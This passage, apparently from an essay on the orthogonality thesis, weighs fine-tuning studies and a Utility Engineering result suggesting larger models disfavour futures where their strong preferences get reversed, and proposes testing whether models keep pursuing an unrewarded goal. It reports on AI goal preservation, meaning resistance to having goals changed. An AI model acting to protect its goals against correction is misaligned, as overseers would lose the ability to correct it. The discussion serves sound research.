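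In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers could make a language model behave worse without making it much less capable at the task. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new situations. These results fit the thesis, but they cover only small changes to systems that had already learned from human writing. A model that gives a hostile answer a quarter of the time doesn't have a stable final goal like the stamp collector's.

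A correlation between capability and good values in existing models wouldn't refute the thesis, because developers might have worked harder on the values of their best models. Stronger evidence against it would come from people trying to build capable systems with some strange goal and failing every time, for reasons other than lack of effort.

*Utility Engineering* has one result that bears on whether goals survive as a mind becomes more capable. The researchers compared how models ranked descriptions of futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models ranked these futures lower when the reversal affected a stronger preference. Häggström would expect this of an agent that judges a new goal by its present one. But the models were only ranking descriptions, and nobody was changing their preferences. A better test would give models of increasing capability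 the same odd goal, stop rewarding them for it, and see which ones kept pursuing it.
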